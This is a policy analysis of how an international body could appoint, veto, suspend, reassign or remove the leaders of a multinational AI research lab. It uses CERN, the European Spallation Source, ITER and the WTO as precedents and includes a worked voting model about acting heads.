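# Appointment and removal powers of an international body over senior officials of an AI research lab

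## What the power is and where it could apply

Appointment and removal powers are the authority to choose the people in charge of an organisation and to end their tenure early. In an AI research lab that several states oversee together, an international body would hold these powers, either an organisation the states have founded or an organ of one. The powers would apply to the head of the lab and the senior officials directly below, who control research, security, safety, deployment or money.

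Suppose a lab has twenty member states, and its head wants to start a training run for a model well beyond anything the lab has built. Seven of the states think the run is unsafe but have failed to persuade the head. Whether they can replace the head depends on which organ has that power, how many votes it needs, who employs the head, and under what law. The seven might do better to challenge the run itself than to try to remove the head.

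### From the member states down to the lab

Several bodies usually stand between a government and the person who gives the order to start a run. The member states send delegates to a governing council, which votes on the lab's main decisions. Below the council there may be an executive board, a smaller group that directs the lab between council meetings. The head of the lab is at the next level down, followed by the other senior officials. Each level typically chooses or approves the people at the level below, who report back to it.

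Some real organisations leave out links in the chain of authority. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has no executive board. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) provides only for a Council and a Director-General with a staff. Each member state has one vote on the Council and can send two delegates. One represents the government's administration and the other the country's scientific interests, according to CERN's *Our Governance*, a description of the structure as of 2026. A directorate sits under the Director-General, and the departments sit under the directorate.

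A body's name can also be misleading. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts a "Member Representative Board" at the top of its proposed lab. Political representatives of the participating countries sit on this board, so it is a governing council rather than an executive board.

The chain also limits what a single government can do. Under the CERN Convention, the Director-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and the member states must not try to influence them in their duties. If the lab in the example had the same rule, none of the seven objecting states could forbid the run by instructing the head directly. Each would have to make its case and win votes in the council.

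Advisory committees are outside the chain. Their members are experts who report and make recommendations, which nobody is required to follow. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee evaluates the scientific merit of proposed activities, and the Council chooses its members for their eminence, without regard to nationality. Under CERN's *Council rules of procedure*, the committee's chair attends the Council along with the Director-General, so the delegates can hear a scientific opinion that has not first passed through the Director-General's office. In the example, a safety committee with the same right could tell the council that the run is dangerous, but it could not stop the run or dismiss anyone.

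### Three settings

Whether the council can reach the head at all depends first on whose employee the head is. There are three main possibilities.

A treaty lab is an intergovernmental organisation, or part of one, and hires its own staff. CERN is the standard example. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a far more ambitious one for AI, which a treaty would make the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that takes up the same plan, proposes that the consortium itself recruit researchers from around the world.

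Hausenloy and colleagues want candidates for the consortium selected for expertise, with checks for conflicts of interest and security and as much international representation as possible. They also want a way to abort training when a model shows signs of dangerous capabilities. But they give no rule for choosing or dismissing the head of the consortium, and they do not say which person or body would order training to stop. These gaps matter more in a monopoly, because there is no rival lab whose work could reveal the head's bad decisions.

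The organisation's own law governs posts in a treaty lab, and national labour law mostly does not apply. CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007, September 2016 version) place its employees under the rules of the international civil service. The CERN Council adopts the Staff Rules, which define the legal relationship between the organisation and its personnel. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has noted that international organisations deal with employment disputes under their own statutes and regulations, and that they can waive their immunity from national courts only in exceptional circumstances.

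A dismissed official may be able to challenge the decision before an international tribunal. The CERN Staff Association's *Internal justice* says that CERN personnel can challenge a final decision before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. The ILO's *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization* allows other international organisations to accept the tribunal's jurisdiction, and allows officials to bring complaints about their terms of appointment even after their employment has ended. *Hierarchy in International Administrative Law* (2015), a law journal article, describes such tribunals as wholly detached from domestic legal systems. They usually base their decisions on the employment contract and the staff rules.

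This matters for the seven states because, in a treaty lab, the governments that want power over the head also write the law governing the post. They can put a removal power into the founding treaty and set out the procedure in staff rules that their own council adopts, without asking any parliament to change its labour code.

Not everyone who works at a treaty lab is its employee. CERN hosts many scientists as "associated" personnel, who normally have a home institution, often the university or institute that employs them. While on site, they come under the Director-General's administrative authority. An AI treaty lab that borrowed its research director from a company on similar terms could end the loan, but not the director's employment with the company.

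In a contracted project, states provide the money and set up an organisation, which contracts one or more AI companies to build the AI. The engineers who start the training run are on a company's payroll. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a project of this type, in which the member states vote on which company gets the contract. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.) The paper does not specify who employs the company's staff. Presumably the company would still employ them, under the employment and company law of its home country.

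When the states' project contracts its work to a company, "the head of the lab" is ambiguous. The project may have its own director, whose post is much like that of a treaty lab's head, and the states could appoint and dismiss that person under the project's rules. The contractor also has a chief executive, who may well be the person who wants to start the run. The states have only the powers over the chief executive that the contract gives them. If the contract doesn't cover management, their remaining option is to move the work to another company, which is a very large step when the complaint is about one manager.

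The supervised company is a still more distant case. A private lab raises its own money and runs its own projects, and the international body supervises it from outside. The company employs its chief executive, whom the board of directors ordinarily appoints and removes under company law. The international body has whatever powers a treaty, a national statute or the company's consent has given it, and these need not include any say over management.

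Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, show how supervision of this kind might look. They sort AI systems into four tiers by the risk to global public safety:

- Systems of negligible risk need no common global rules.
- Systems of manageable risk need a licence, which national authorities can administer so long as they follow global standards.
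- Systems of tolerable but higher risk may exist only inside an international joint lab.
- Nobody may build systems of unacceptable risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms are available.

The suggested licence conditions include third-party safety evaluations and enough cybersecurity to keep determined adversaries from stealing the model. These concern the system and how well the company guards it, not whether the company's managers are suitable. A body could in principle add a condition about managers, but a licensing regime can be quite strict without covering appointments.

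The same paper also shows that the settings can coexist in a single agreement, which would license companies for the second tier and set up a joint lab for the third. The council at the top might be able to dismiss the head of the joint lab but not the head of a company one tier down, even if both had done the same thing.

### Power over persons and power over decisions

The seven states in the example could target either the head of the lab or the training run. Power over persons is control of who holds a post. Petropoulos and colleagues give this power to a Member Representative Board, which appoints the lab's Executive Director and can replace that person if necessary. Power over decisions is control of what the person in the post may do. In the plan of Cass-Beggs and colleagues, the joint lab may train a system above the licensing ceiling only if a technical agency recommends it, the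 potential global benefits justify it and the council authorises it. Their list of the council's functions includes amending the protocol, setting risk thresholds, choosing priorities for joint development and deciding on enforcement, but not appointing the head of the lab.

A group of states can have enough votes to block a programme but too few to dismiss the head, even when both decisions require the same majority. CERN's Convention requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states to approve a new programme or to dismiss a Director-General, which is fourteen votes in a body of twenty. Suppose the lab in the example has copied both rules and the training run counts as a new programme. The seven states that object to the run can stop it by voting no, because only thirteen states remain. To dismiss the head they need fourteen votes in favour, so they must win over seven states that currently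 see nothing wrong with the run.

On these numbers, the objectors should try to block the training run rather than replace the head. But this argument depends heavily on whether a run counts as a "programme". The programmes in CERN's Convention are things like the construction and operation of a laboratory with a new accelerator. A training run might be more like an experiment within a programme that the council approved two years ago. If so, there is no new programme to approve, the seven have no blocking vote, and replacing the head starts to look like the only option.

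A treaty can narrow this gap by listing the decisions that must come to the council, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues do for training above the ceiling, but it matters which decisions are listed. Forethought's draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority of votes for a set of major decisions, including when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Starting a training run is not on the list, so a simple majority would settle it. Since the United States would hold 52% of the votes, the other members could not block a run it wanted unless the run breached the scaling policy that the draft also requires. This fits Forethought's aim, stated in the introduction to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), of giving the other countries meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions while the United States runs things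 day to day.

The power to dismiss the lab's head and the power to refuse a run are poor substitutes for each other. If the council only dismisses the head, a deputy who agrees with the old head can start the run the next morning, unless the council also forbids it or appoints an acting head who will wait. Refusing the run leaves the same person in charge, who can propose a slightly smaller version the next month and is well placed to influence what the council hears about it.

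To vote on a run, a council of diplomats and civil servants has to assess a technical proposal, which is why Petropoulos and colleagues give their board two independent expert boards. Although politicians judge people all the time, voting on the head in the example would require the same technical judgement, because the case against the head is that the run is unsafe. The delegates would also be using that judgement to decide something larger than whether the run should go ahead.

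### The position at the end of November 2026

A search of news from November 2026 found no international body that can appoint or dismiss the leaders of a frontier AI lab, meaning one that trains the most capable models. This is weaker evidence than a survey of treaties, because news coverage could have missed a provision in some EU, UN or Council of Europe text. Still, a power to remove the head of a leading AI company would be hard to overlook, and the main developments of the autumn also suggest that no such power exists.

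In September, OpenAI voluntarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for shared standards that would limit how far AI may surpass people and require developers to prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) names chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman as co-authors of the post. Such standards would give people outside the companies power over the companies' decisions if those outsiders could enforce them. The post does not propose a body to enforce the standards or discuss who should run a lab.

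Public authorities have not gone further on this point. On 29 September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The critical commentary *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. The accord also involves only one government.

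Calls for international action on AI have grown. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before, and must now do the same for AI. A week later, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The statement welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that world leaders had made at the United Nations, and said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

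CERN's member states have had the legal power to dismiss its Director-General since the 1950s. But most leading AI developers are companies, whose boards, owners and national laws determine who runs them.

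## Appointment, veto, reassignment, suspension and removal compared

A governing council that wants to replace the head of a lab can vote to dismiss them. It can also suspend them, wait for their term to end, or refuse to approve their chosen deputies. These powers differ in who starts the process, who decides, what happens if nobody decides, and who fills the post afterwards. The table shows the usual arrangements, though a treaty can change any of them.

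| Power | Who starts it | Who decides | If nobody decides | Who fills the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Whoever may nominate | The appointing organ | The post stays empty, or an acting head runs the lab | The appointee |
| Confirmation veto | The nominator | The vetoing body, but only yes or no | The nominee does not take office | An acting head, until a nominee passes |
| Refusal to renew | Nobody: the term has a fixed end | The appointing organ | The official leaves | A new appointee or an acting head |
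| Reassignment | Usually the official's superior | Usually the same superior | The official stays in the post | Usually the superior's choice |
| Suspension | The suspending body, or an investigator | The suspending body | The official keeps working | A stand-in, since the post is not vacant |
| Removal | A member state, or the removing organ | The removing organ | The official stays in the post | An acting head, then a new appointee |

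### Appointment and the confirmation veto

The power to appoint gives less control when someone else draws up the list of candidates. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), only member governments can nominate candidates for Director-General, and each may nominate only its own nationals. The WTO's *Procedures for the Appointment of Directors-General* (2003) allow one month for nominations, three for candidates to make themselves known to members and two for narrowing the field. The members look for someone they can all accept, and vote only as a last resort.

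CERN's Council appoints the Director-General itself but has less freedom over the directorate. According to CERN's *Director-General*, the Director-General proposes the directorate's members to the Council. The Council can reject a nominee, but it cannot simply appoint someone the Director-General has not proposed.

A confirmation veto is the power to block a candidate whom someone else has nominated. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses "institutional veto" for a different power, which would halt the transfer or deployment of research. A veto is stronger than a right to give advice, and one organisation can use both. At the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, a committee of member states approves the candidates for deputy head but only advises on those for assistant head, according to a WIPO document on the 2020 appointments. In an AI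 lab, the council could block an unsuitable candidate for safety director only if the rules required its approval rather than its advice.

The weakness of a veto is that it cannot fill the post. A council can reject ten nominees in a row and still not get the person it wants, while someone else runs the lab.

One advantage of appointment over removal is that the evidence is easier to interpret. *Removal as Political Question*, an American law article, argues that a president can learn more from a candidate's past employment and formal qualifications than from noisy signals of how an official already in office is performing. A council could likewise study how a candidate handled safety decisions in earlier jobs. With a sitting head, it would have to work out whether a bad result was the head's fault. Still, a good record with weaker models might be a poor guide to how someone will behave with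 a much stronger one.

### Letting a term run out

A fixed term can end an official's tenure without a removal vote. A WTO Director-General serves four years and can be reappointed once, for up to four more. Under the rules, reappointment is not automatic, and an incumbent who wants to stay becomes a candidate like any other.

A deadlock therefore keeps the head in office when the council is voting on removal, but ends the head's tenure when it is voting on renewal. Under CERN's two-thirds rule, the seven objecting states in the lab of twenty are too few to dismiss the head. But if reappointment needs the same majority as a first appointment, the head needs fourteen votes to stay, and the seven can block that without proving misconduct or winning over another state.

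The seven do, however, have to wait for the head's term to end, and if three years remain, the training run will be long over by then. They also cannot choose the successor, who will need fourteen votes too. A holdover clause, under which officials stay until a successor takes office, would remove the seven's advantage entirely, because a deadlock would again keep the head in place.

It also matters whether senior officials' terms end together. In 2014 WIPO aligned the terms of its deputy and assistant heads with the Director General's, so that they all expired on 30 September 2020. The WTO has its deputies' terms end after the head's, for continuity. Aligned terms would let an AI lab's council replace the entire leadership at once. Staggered terms would leave experienced deputies to run the lab between heads, though they may well be the old head's allies.

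### Suspension

Suspension temporarily removes an official's powers while the post stays open. It can be done faster than dismissal. A council that learns on Monday of a dangerous run planned for Friday would struggle to complete a fair dismissal in time, but it could suspend the lab's head while it investigates.

A suspended official still holds the post, so a rule about filling vacancies may not provide a stand-in. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the governor of the central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from performing his duties (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank*, 2019). For months he could not appoint a deputy to represent Latvia at the European Central Bank's policy meetings, according to the news report *Latvia violated EU law in removing ECB policymaker, court rules*. If a lab's rules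 had the same gap, suspending its safety director could leave nobody entitled to sign off the safety tests or refuse to.

A suspension also needs an end date, after which the official returns unless the council has decided otherwise. A council that can suspend an official indefinitely and choose the stand-in gets nearly everything that removal would give it. If suspension also takes fewer votes than removal, the council can use it to avoid the higher threshold meant to protect officials from removal.

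### Reassignment

Reassignment moves an official to another post without ending their employment. It matters mainly for the senior officials just below the head of a lab, because the head has no equivalent post to move to.

Reassignment looks much milder than dismissal. A safety director who becomes "senior adviser on long-term strategy" may keep the same grade, salary, pension and a desk in the building, and nobody has accused them of anything. The move can also be justified, for example by a conflict of interest or a new project that needs the official's skills.

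Most of a senior official's authority belongs to the post. When the official is reassigned, the replacement inherits the right to hold up a training run, the staff who carry out the tests and the invitation to council meetings. If the head chooses the replacement, the head has swapped an internal opponent for an ally, and the reassignment has the same effect on the lab's decisions as a dismissal.

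Reassignment can avoid the safeguards that come with dismissal. Under a 2011 text of CERN's staff rules, the Director-General must consult a three-member board before anyone dismisses a Council-appointed staff member for unsatisfactory service. The President of the Council picks the board, which hears both the Director-General and the staff member and gives the President its opinion. Only dismissal triggers this procedure. A lab that copied the rule without adding protections for transfers would protect its safety director from dismissal but not from a transfer that took away the job's powers. A head who expected the board to side with the safety director would have a reason to choose a transfer instead.

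Unrestricted transfers would also weaken the council. Under CERN's Convention, the Council appoints and dismisses staff on the Director-General's recommendation, so the Director-General cannot dismiss a Council appointee alone. If the head of an AI lab under such a rule could still transfer the council's appointees freely, the council would control who entered a post but not how long they stayed. An international tribunal can examine whether a transfer was really a punishment, but its ruling would probably come long after the disputed training run.

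One remedy is to attach the safeguards to the official's powers instead of the employment contract. The treaty would list the powers of each senior post, and removing any of them without the holder's consent would require the same approval and hearing as a dismissal. A head with sensible plans for a reorganisation would then need the council's approval whenever a senior official objected. That drawback seems acceptable for posts whose purpose is to check the head, such as safety and security, but perhaps not for the others.

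### Who chooses the acting head?

Removal leaves a vacancy, so an international body has to consider who would fill it before dismissing an official. *Congress's Anti-Removal Power* (2023) argues that this discourages dismissals in the United States, because a president who removes an official has no guarantee that the Senate will confirm a replacement. If the international body could remove an AI lab's officials but the lab's management nominated their successors, the body would have even more reason to hesitate than a president, who at least chooses the nominee.

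Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled local referendums on public spending in which one group, the agenda setter, makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If voters refuse, they get a fallback set in advance by law. They accept any offer at least as good for them as the fallback, so a worse fallback lets the setter ask for more. In Oregon, for example, the fallback for a school district's budget depended on a base figure from 1916, and in many districts it was zero. The model predicts that these districts would spend more on schools than districts with a generous fallback, because their voters would lose more by refusing. Romer and Rosenthal had not yet tested this prediction.

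In an appointment, the nominator is the setter, the nominee is the offer and the acting head is the fallback. For example, suppose that on a scale of caution from 0 to 10, the lab's management wants a head at 2, the international body wants one at 8, and the acting head is at 4. Each side prefers whoever is closest to its own position, and the body confirms the nominee if it finds the nominee and the acting head equally good.

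In the first case, the body can remove the head but has no say over the successor. After a removal, management would appoint someone at 2, six points from what the body wants. The body expects this, so it keeps the incumbent, who is only four points away.

If the body also has a confirmation veto but management chooses the acting head, management appoints an acting head at 1 and then nominates someone at 2. The body confirms the nominee, who is six points from its ideal, because rejection would leave the acting head in place, seven points away. The result is still 2, so the veto has achieved nothing, and the body is still better off keeping the incumbent.

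Finally, suppose the body names the acting head and finds someone at 7. Management still makes the nomination, but the body will now reject anyone more than one point from its ideal, since the acting head is already that close. Only nominees between 7 and 9 can pass, and management likes 7 best of these. Whether it nominates someone at 7 or nobody, the lab has a head at 7. The body therefore removes the incumbent, because this outcome is three points better for it than keeping them.

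The only change from the previous case is who names the acting head. The same reasoning gives the result for an acting head at any other point on the scale:

| Acting head | Nominees the body would confirm | Management's nominee | Does the body remove the incumbent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 3 to 10 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 5 to 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 7 | 7 to 9 | 7 | Yes |
| 8 | 8 only | 8 | Yes |
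| 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 | Yes |

Removal is worth using whenever the acting head is more cautious than the incumbent. The body does not have to choose the acting head itself. If the treaty made the safety director acting head automatically, and that person stood at 5, the body would gain from removing the incumbent. Whether a removal power is usable can therefore depend on who controls the interim post. An acting head can also be too cautious. In the bottom row, an acting head at 10 is more cautious than even the body wants, which lets management get a 6 confirmed.

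CERN's Convention lets the Council postpone an appointment for as long as it considers necessary, choose who acts in the meantime and set that person's powers. The WTO's General Council must pick an interim head from the existing deputies. If an AI lab adopted the WTO's rule and the outgoing head had chosen the deputies, the council might find only candidates between 1 and 3.

Driesen (2025) proposes another way to close the gap. The US Congress would forbid the president to remove an agency head until the president had nominated a qualified successor, or until the Senate had confirmed one. The idea is old, and Driesen discusses a reading of Alexander Hamilton, a framer of the US Constitution, in which appointing a successor is what removes an officer. The rule restrains the president, who both removes and nominates. In the lab, management nominates, so the version that waits for confirmation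 would keep the incumbent in place until a successor was confirmed. Management could then keep its head at 4 by nominating nobody. This would protect the body from a head worse than the incumbent but also prevent it from getting a better one.

American practice suggests that politicians treat interim posts as a source of power. *Making Appointment the Means of Presidential Removal of Officers* (2021) gives the example of President Trump, who secured the removal of Kirstjen Nielsen as head of the Department of Homeland Security without nominating a successor. Kinane (2021), in *Control without Confirmation*, collected data on vacancies in fifteen US departments from 1977 to 2016. Interim appointees were more likely when the president wanted to expand an agency's work and the post had a substantial capacity to do so. Kinane concludes that presidents can evade Senate confirmation by moving first.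 However, O'Connell (2020), in *Actings*, suggests that acting officials bring expertise and stability, and that the Senate, which holds the veto, may sometimes prefer them to the president's nominees.

A post can also stay empty. An earlier draft, Kinane (2019), treats this as a separate fallback that tends to produce inaction. Inaction might suit a cautious international body well, provided that no large run could start without the head's signature. If the deputies could sign instead, an empty post would put them in charge.

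### When the assumptions fail

The model treats the international body as a single person, but twenty states may not agree on an acting head. The WTO's members failed to agree on one in 2020, after Director-General Roberto Azevêdo announced he would leave a year early, even though the rules required them to designate one of four deputies. Reuters' *WTO set to skip naming acting chief* (2020) attributed the deadlock to Washington's insistence on an American. China, Venezuela and Cuba opposed the American deputy, Alan Wolff, while the EU preferred his colleague Karl Brauner, as ThePrint reported. The United States offered to let the two men alternate monthly, but this did not win consensus either.

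In the end all four deputies kept their existing duties and consulted the council's chair, according to the WTO's *General Council agrees guidelines for final stage of DG selection* (2020). The chair had called the choice of an acting head "very much a housekeeping matter". The Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, asked whether he had taken on that role in practice. A trade secretariat can probably manage like this for a while, but in an AI lab the same outcome could leave nobody with clear authority to stop a run. The treaty could avoid this by naming a deputy who takes over automatically if the council has not chosen within, say, a week.

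Everyone in the model also knows everyone else's position. In practice, an acting head who appears to be at 7 might actually be at 1, and management would then get its nominee at 2 approved. If the body's loss is proportional to distance, removing the incumbent means a loss of 1 if the body has judged the acting head correctly and 6 if it has not, while keeping the incumbent means a certain loss of 4. The body should therefore remove the incumbent only if it is more than 40% sure of its judgment. Management can also make mistakes: if it overestimates what the body will accept, the body rejects its nominee and the acting head stays longer than management planned.

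Romer and Rosenthal's voters vote only once, but a dispute over a lab could last for years, so much depends on what happens when the acting head's time runs out. Kinane's 2019 draft gives the usual limit for US acting officials as nearly 300 days, or more than 720 if nominations fail. Suppose the lab had a 300-day limit and management chose the next acting head. Management could refuse to nominate anyone, wait for the body's acting head at 7 to leave, and install its own at 2. The body would have gained about ten months of caution, which might still be valuable if a dangerous run was imminent.

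A further rule can stop an acting head from moving directly into the permanent job. Brookings' *Acting leaders* recounts how Mark Esper had to step down as acting US defence secretary in July 2019 once the Senate received his formal nomination. Under such a rule, the body could not count on its acting head staying in charge if management nominated that person for the permanent job.

The model ignores any harm from conflict, but dismissing a head could lead researchers to resign or delay safety work. With the acting head at 7, removal brings the lab three points closer to what the body wants, so the body should not remove the head if it expects the disruption to do more harm than that gain is worth. With an acting head at 5, the body gains only one point, and a small disruption would be enough to deter it.

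In the model, people also have fixed positions, and the lab does exactly what its head wants. In practice, an incumbent who sees that removal would lead to a head at 7 might start to act like one, so the removal power would have an effect without a vote. That effect may not be entirely good. Gailmard (2025), in *The politics of presidential removals*, models appointees whose career concerns distort how they use their staff's expertise. Staff can also limit a new head. Gailmard (2023) argues that appointees in managerial roles may make concessions to the bureaucracy to secure its cooperation. An acting head at 7 whose engineers stand at 2 might have to settle for running the lab at 5.

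### Two hard cases

The first case is a research director who keeps the title, office and salary but can no longer log in to the computing cluster. This is not removal under a strict definition, because the director's tenure continues, and it is not reassignment, because there is no new post. A lockout with an end date is effectively a suspension, but one without an end date does not fit any row of the table. A system administrator acting on a manager's request may be the one who decides.

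In the Latvian case, the EU court held that barring a central bank governor from his duties, even temporarily, counts as relieving him from office, as reported in The Baltic Times' *European Court of Justice annuls decision suspending Bank of Latvia president Rimsevics* (2019). The court looked at what the governor could still do and gave little weight to the title he kept. At an AI lab, a restriction could likewise count as removal if it prevents an official from performing the main duties of the post. Losing access to the computing cluster would meet this test for a research director, who could no longer see or stop what is running, but not for a finance director, who could work much as before.

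The court was interpreting the rules for central bank governors, so a lab's treaty would have to adopt the test expressly. It would also need an exception for short lockouts so that, for example, the security team could close the director's account for two days after a password theft without first calling a meeting of the member governments.

In the second case, the council tells the head that it has the votes for removal, and the head resigns that evening. This is formally a resignation, but the council started the process, and the head would have lost the post anyway. Snyder (2022), in *American Civil–Military Relations and Presidential Power of Removal*, lists General Stanley McChrystal's forced resignation under President Obama alongside outright dismissals. That is sensible when measuring how often a removal power has had an effect, because a count of formal dismissals would miss resignations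 forced by the threat of removal. A threat without the votes behind it is different, because a head who refused to resign would have kept the job.

Whether a departure is labelled a removal or a resignation could also decide who runs the lab next. A treaty might let the council name the acting head after a removal but let management do so after a resignation. A head about to lose the removal vote could then resign first, and management could install its acting head at 1. The council would be back in the second version of the worked example, with a confirmation veto and a result of 2. CERN's Convention avoids this problem by letting the Council choose the acting head whatever the cause of the vacancy.

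## How existing international laboratories choose and dismiss their leaders

Three large laboratories give their member states different powers over their leaders. At CERN, the states choose the head and approve the directors whom the head proposes. At the European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Lund, Sweden, the states can appoint and dismiss all senior management without waiting for a proposal. At ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, every member must agree to any change of head.

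### CERN: the head proposes the team

Article VI of CERN's Convention requires a two-thirds majority of the Council's members to appoint a Director-General for a "defined period" or to dismiss one. The term is usually five years. The article lists no grounds for dismissal. The Council had twenty-four members when the European Physical Society published *Professor Costas Fountas elected as next President of the CERN Council*, so either decision took sixteen votes.

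Because the threshold counts every member state, a delegation that abstains or misses the meeting has the same effect as one that votes no. Nine states could keep a failing Director-General in office by not voting. In practice, dismissal may require even more votes, since the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can, according to CERN's description of its governance.

CERN's Director-General is also the Council's secretary, which makes a surprise dismissal difficult. Under the Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), five member states can call an extraordinary session, but the Director-General, as secretary, sends out the notice, normally at least ten days ahead. A state that wants the Council to vote on a written proposal must ask the President of the Council and the Director-General for one a month before the session. The President can shorten this by submitting the proposal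 personally and waiving the notice period in cases of extreme urgency. Even then, any state can insist that delegates have the proposal seven days before they vote.

A contested dismissal would therefore take about a week at best, and the Director-General would know about it throughout. This notice is fair to the accused, but at an AI lab it would give the head a week to start the disputed training run.

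At CERN, the Director-General proposes both the directors and the department heads, according to Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, a presentation from the organisation's legal service. Each appointment needs the same two-thirds majority, so the nine states that could block a Director-General's dismissal could also block a director's appointment.

The most recent change of leadership shows how this works. The Council selected the British physicist Mark Thomson on 6 November 2024, for a five-year term starting on 1 January 2026, as Nikhef's *CERN Council selects Mark Thomson as next Director-General* (2024) reported. Thomson was a member of the Council at the time, according to Physics World's *UK particle physicist Mark Thomson selected as next CERN boss*. He spent much of the following year building his team, and went back to the Council three times:

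- In March 2025 the Council endorsed the structure of the new directorate. Thomson had not yet chosen any names, according to Thomson, in *CERN management structure for 2026–2030*.
- In June it approved his five directors, whom he introduced, along with a chief information officer, in Thomson's *CERN management structure for 2026–2030, part 2*.
- In September it approved the department heads. The new leadership team had agreed on the nominations together, after inviting staff to express interest, as described in Thomson's *CERN management structure for 2026–2030, part 3*.

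Deciding which posts to create before choosing who fills them seems a good idea for an AI lab too. A council can discuss whether the lab needs a separate safety director more honestly when no delegate has a favourite for the job. It can also decide whom that director will report to. In Thomson's structure, the department for health, safety and environmental protection belongs to the site operations sector, but its head reports directly to the Director-General. A similar arrangement would let an AI lab's safety chief bypass an obstructive director, though it wouldn't help if the head of the lab were obstructive.

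Thomson's accounts mention no rejected nominees. The delegates may have deferred to him, or he may have sounded them out beforehand and dropped anyone they disliked. Outsiders can't easily tell, because CERN normally keeps appointment papers confidential and the minutes of the Council's closed meetings usually record only the conclusions. The delegates' veto may have influenced every nomination, even though nobody has visibly used it.

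### The European Spallation Source: the states can pick the whole team

The European Spallation Source is a European Research Infrastructure Consortium, an EU legal form for research facilities shared by several states. Under its consolidated statutes (European Spallation Source, 2021), its Council can appoint, suspend or dismiss the Director General by a qualified majority. The Council can also appoint or dismiss senior managers by the same majority, and it defines which posts count as senior management.

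CERN's Council has a say over more posts, including the thirteen department heads in its 2026 structure, but it acts on the Director-General's recommendation. The European Spallation Source's statutes do not require such a recommendation. Its Director General prepares administrative decisions for the Council and so presumably suggests names normally, but the Council could dismiss a deputy whom the Director General wanted to keep.

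The difference between CERN's rule and the European Spallation Source's would matter in an AI lab where the head and the deputies all favour a dangerous run. Under CERN's rule, the council could dismiss the head and choose an acting head, but it would then have to wait for that person to recommend dismissing the deputies. The European Spallation Source's rule would let the council dismiss all of them at one meeting, if it had the votes.

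The qualified majority is more complicated than CERN's because a proposal has to pass two tests. Members have votes in proportion to what they pay towards construction, and at least 67% of the votes represented at the meeting must be in favour. Also, no more than half of the members may vote against.

Sweden, the host, pledged €645 million, or 35% of a construction cost capped at €1,843 million. Without Sweden the others could reach only 65%, so on these figures Sweden alone could block the appointment or dismissal of any senior manager. Sweden, Denmark, Germany, France and Italy together have about 72%, enough to pass the first test. But the facility has thirteen members, and if seven of the other eight voted no, the proposal would fail the second test. The statutes require the Council to revisit the distribution of votes once the facility starts operating.

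The power of the seven objecting states in the lab of twenty depends on how much they pay. If they contribute 70% of the budget, they pass the weighted test on their own and can dismiss the head if at least three of the other thirteen states abstain, because that leaves at most ten against. If they contribute 20%, they can't even block a reappointment, because the other thirteen have 80% of the votes and seven is less than half of the members. Under CERN's rule, the seven could have blocked the reappointment whatever they paid.

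A valid meeting also requires delegates from 67% of the members, which is nine of the thirteen. Five small contributors could therefore prevent a vote on the Director General that they expect to lose by staying away.

The Council can also name a stand-in when the top post is vacant and decide what powers that person has. A stand-in has handled large decisions at the European Spallation Source. In May 2021, according to a meeting report (European Spallation Source, 2021), the Council authorised an Acting Director General to take up a second cash facility, which would supersede the cap on that year's budget, while the project was revising its cost and schedule. We can't tell from this example or from the statutes alone how the Council would use its power over senior managers in a serious dispute with the head.

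### ITER: unanimity and divided authority

ITER has seven members: the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The text of their agreement accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The ITER Council appoints the Director-General for five years and can extend the term once, by up to five more. The Council must be unanimous to appoint or replace the Director-General or to extend the term. A single member can therefore block the removal of a Director-General whom the other six want to replace, or refuse an extension that they support.

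Deputies are easier to appoint than the head. The Director-General proposes senior staff, and if the members can't reach consensus, the Council decides by a vote weighted by contributions. The articles on the Council and the staff don't expressly give the Council power to dismiss them. The agreement also calls for an adequate distribution of posts among the members in relation to their contributions, so nationality affects who gets the jobs.

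Nationality affected the choice of ITER's Director-General from the beginning. After Japan lost to Europe in the competition to host the reactor, Euratom agreed as part of the settlement to support a Japanese nominee for the post, according to a European Commission paper on the negotiations. The partners named Kaname Ikeda as their nominee in November 2005 and agreed on a top management team before signing the treaty, as CORDIS's *ITER partners agree on management team* reported. They later extended Japan's privilege, and in 2010 Osamu Motojima became the second Japanese head. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) describes the original right as a consolation for losing the site. States might bargain over an AI lab in the same way, with one getting the data centre and another the post of safety director.

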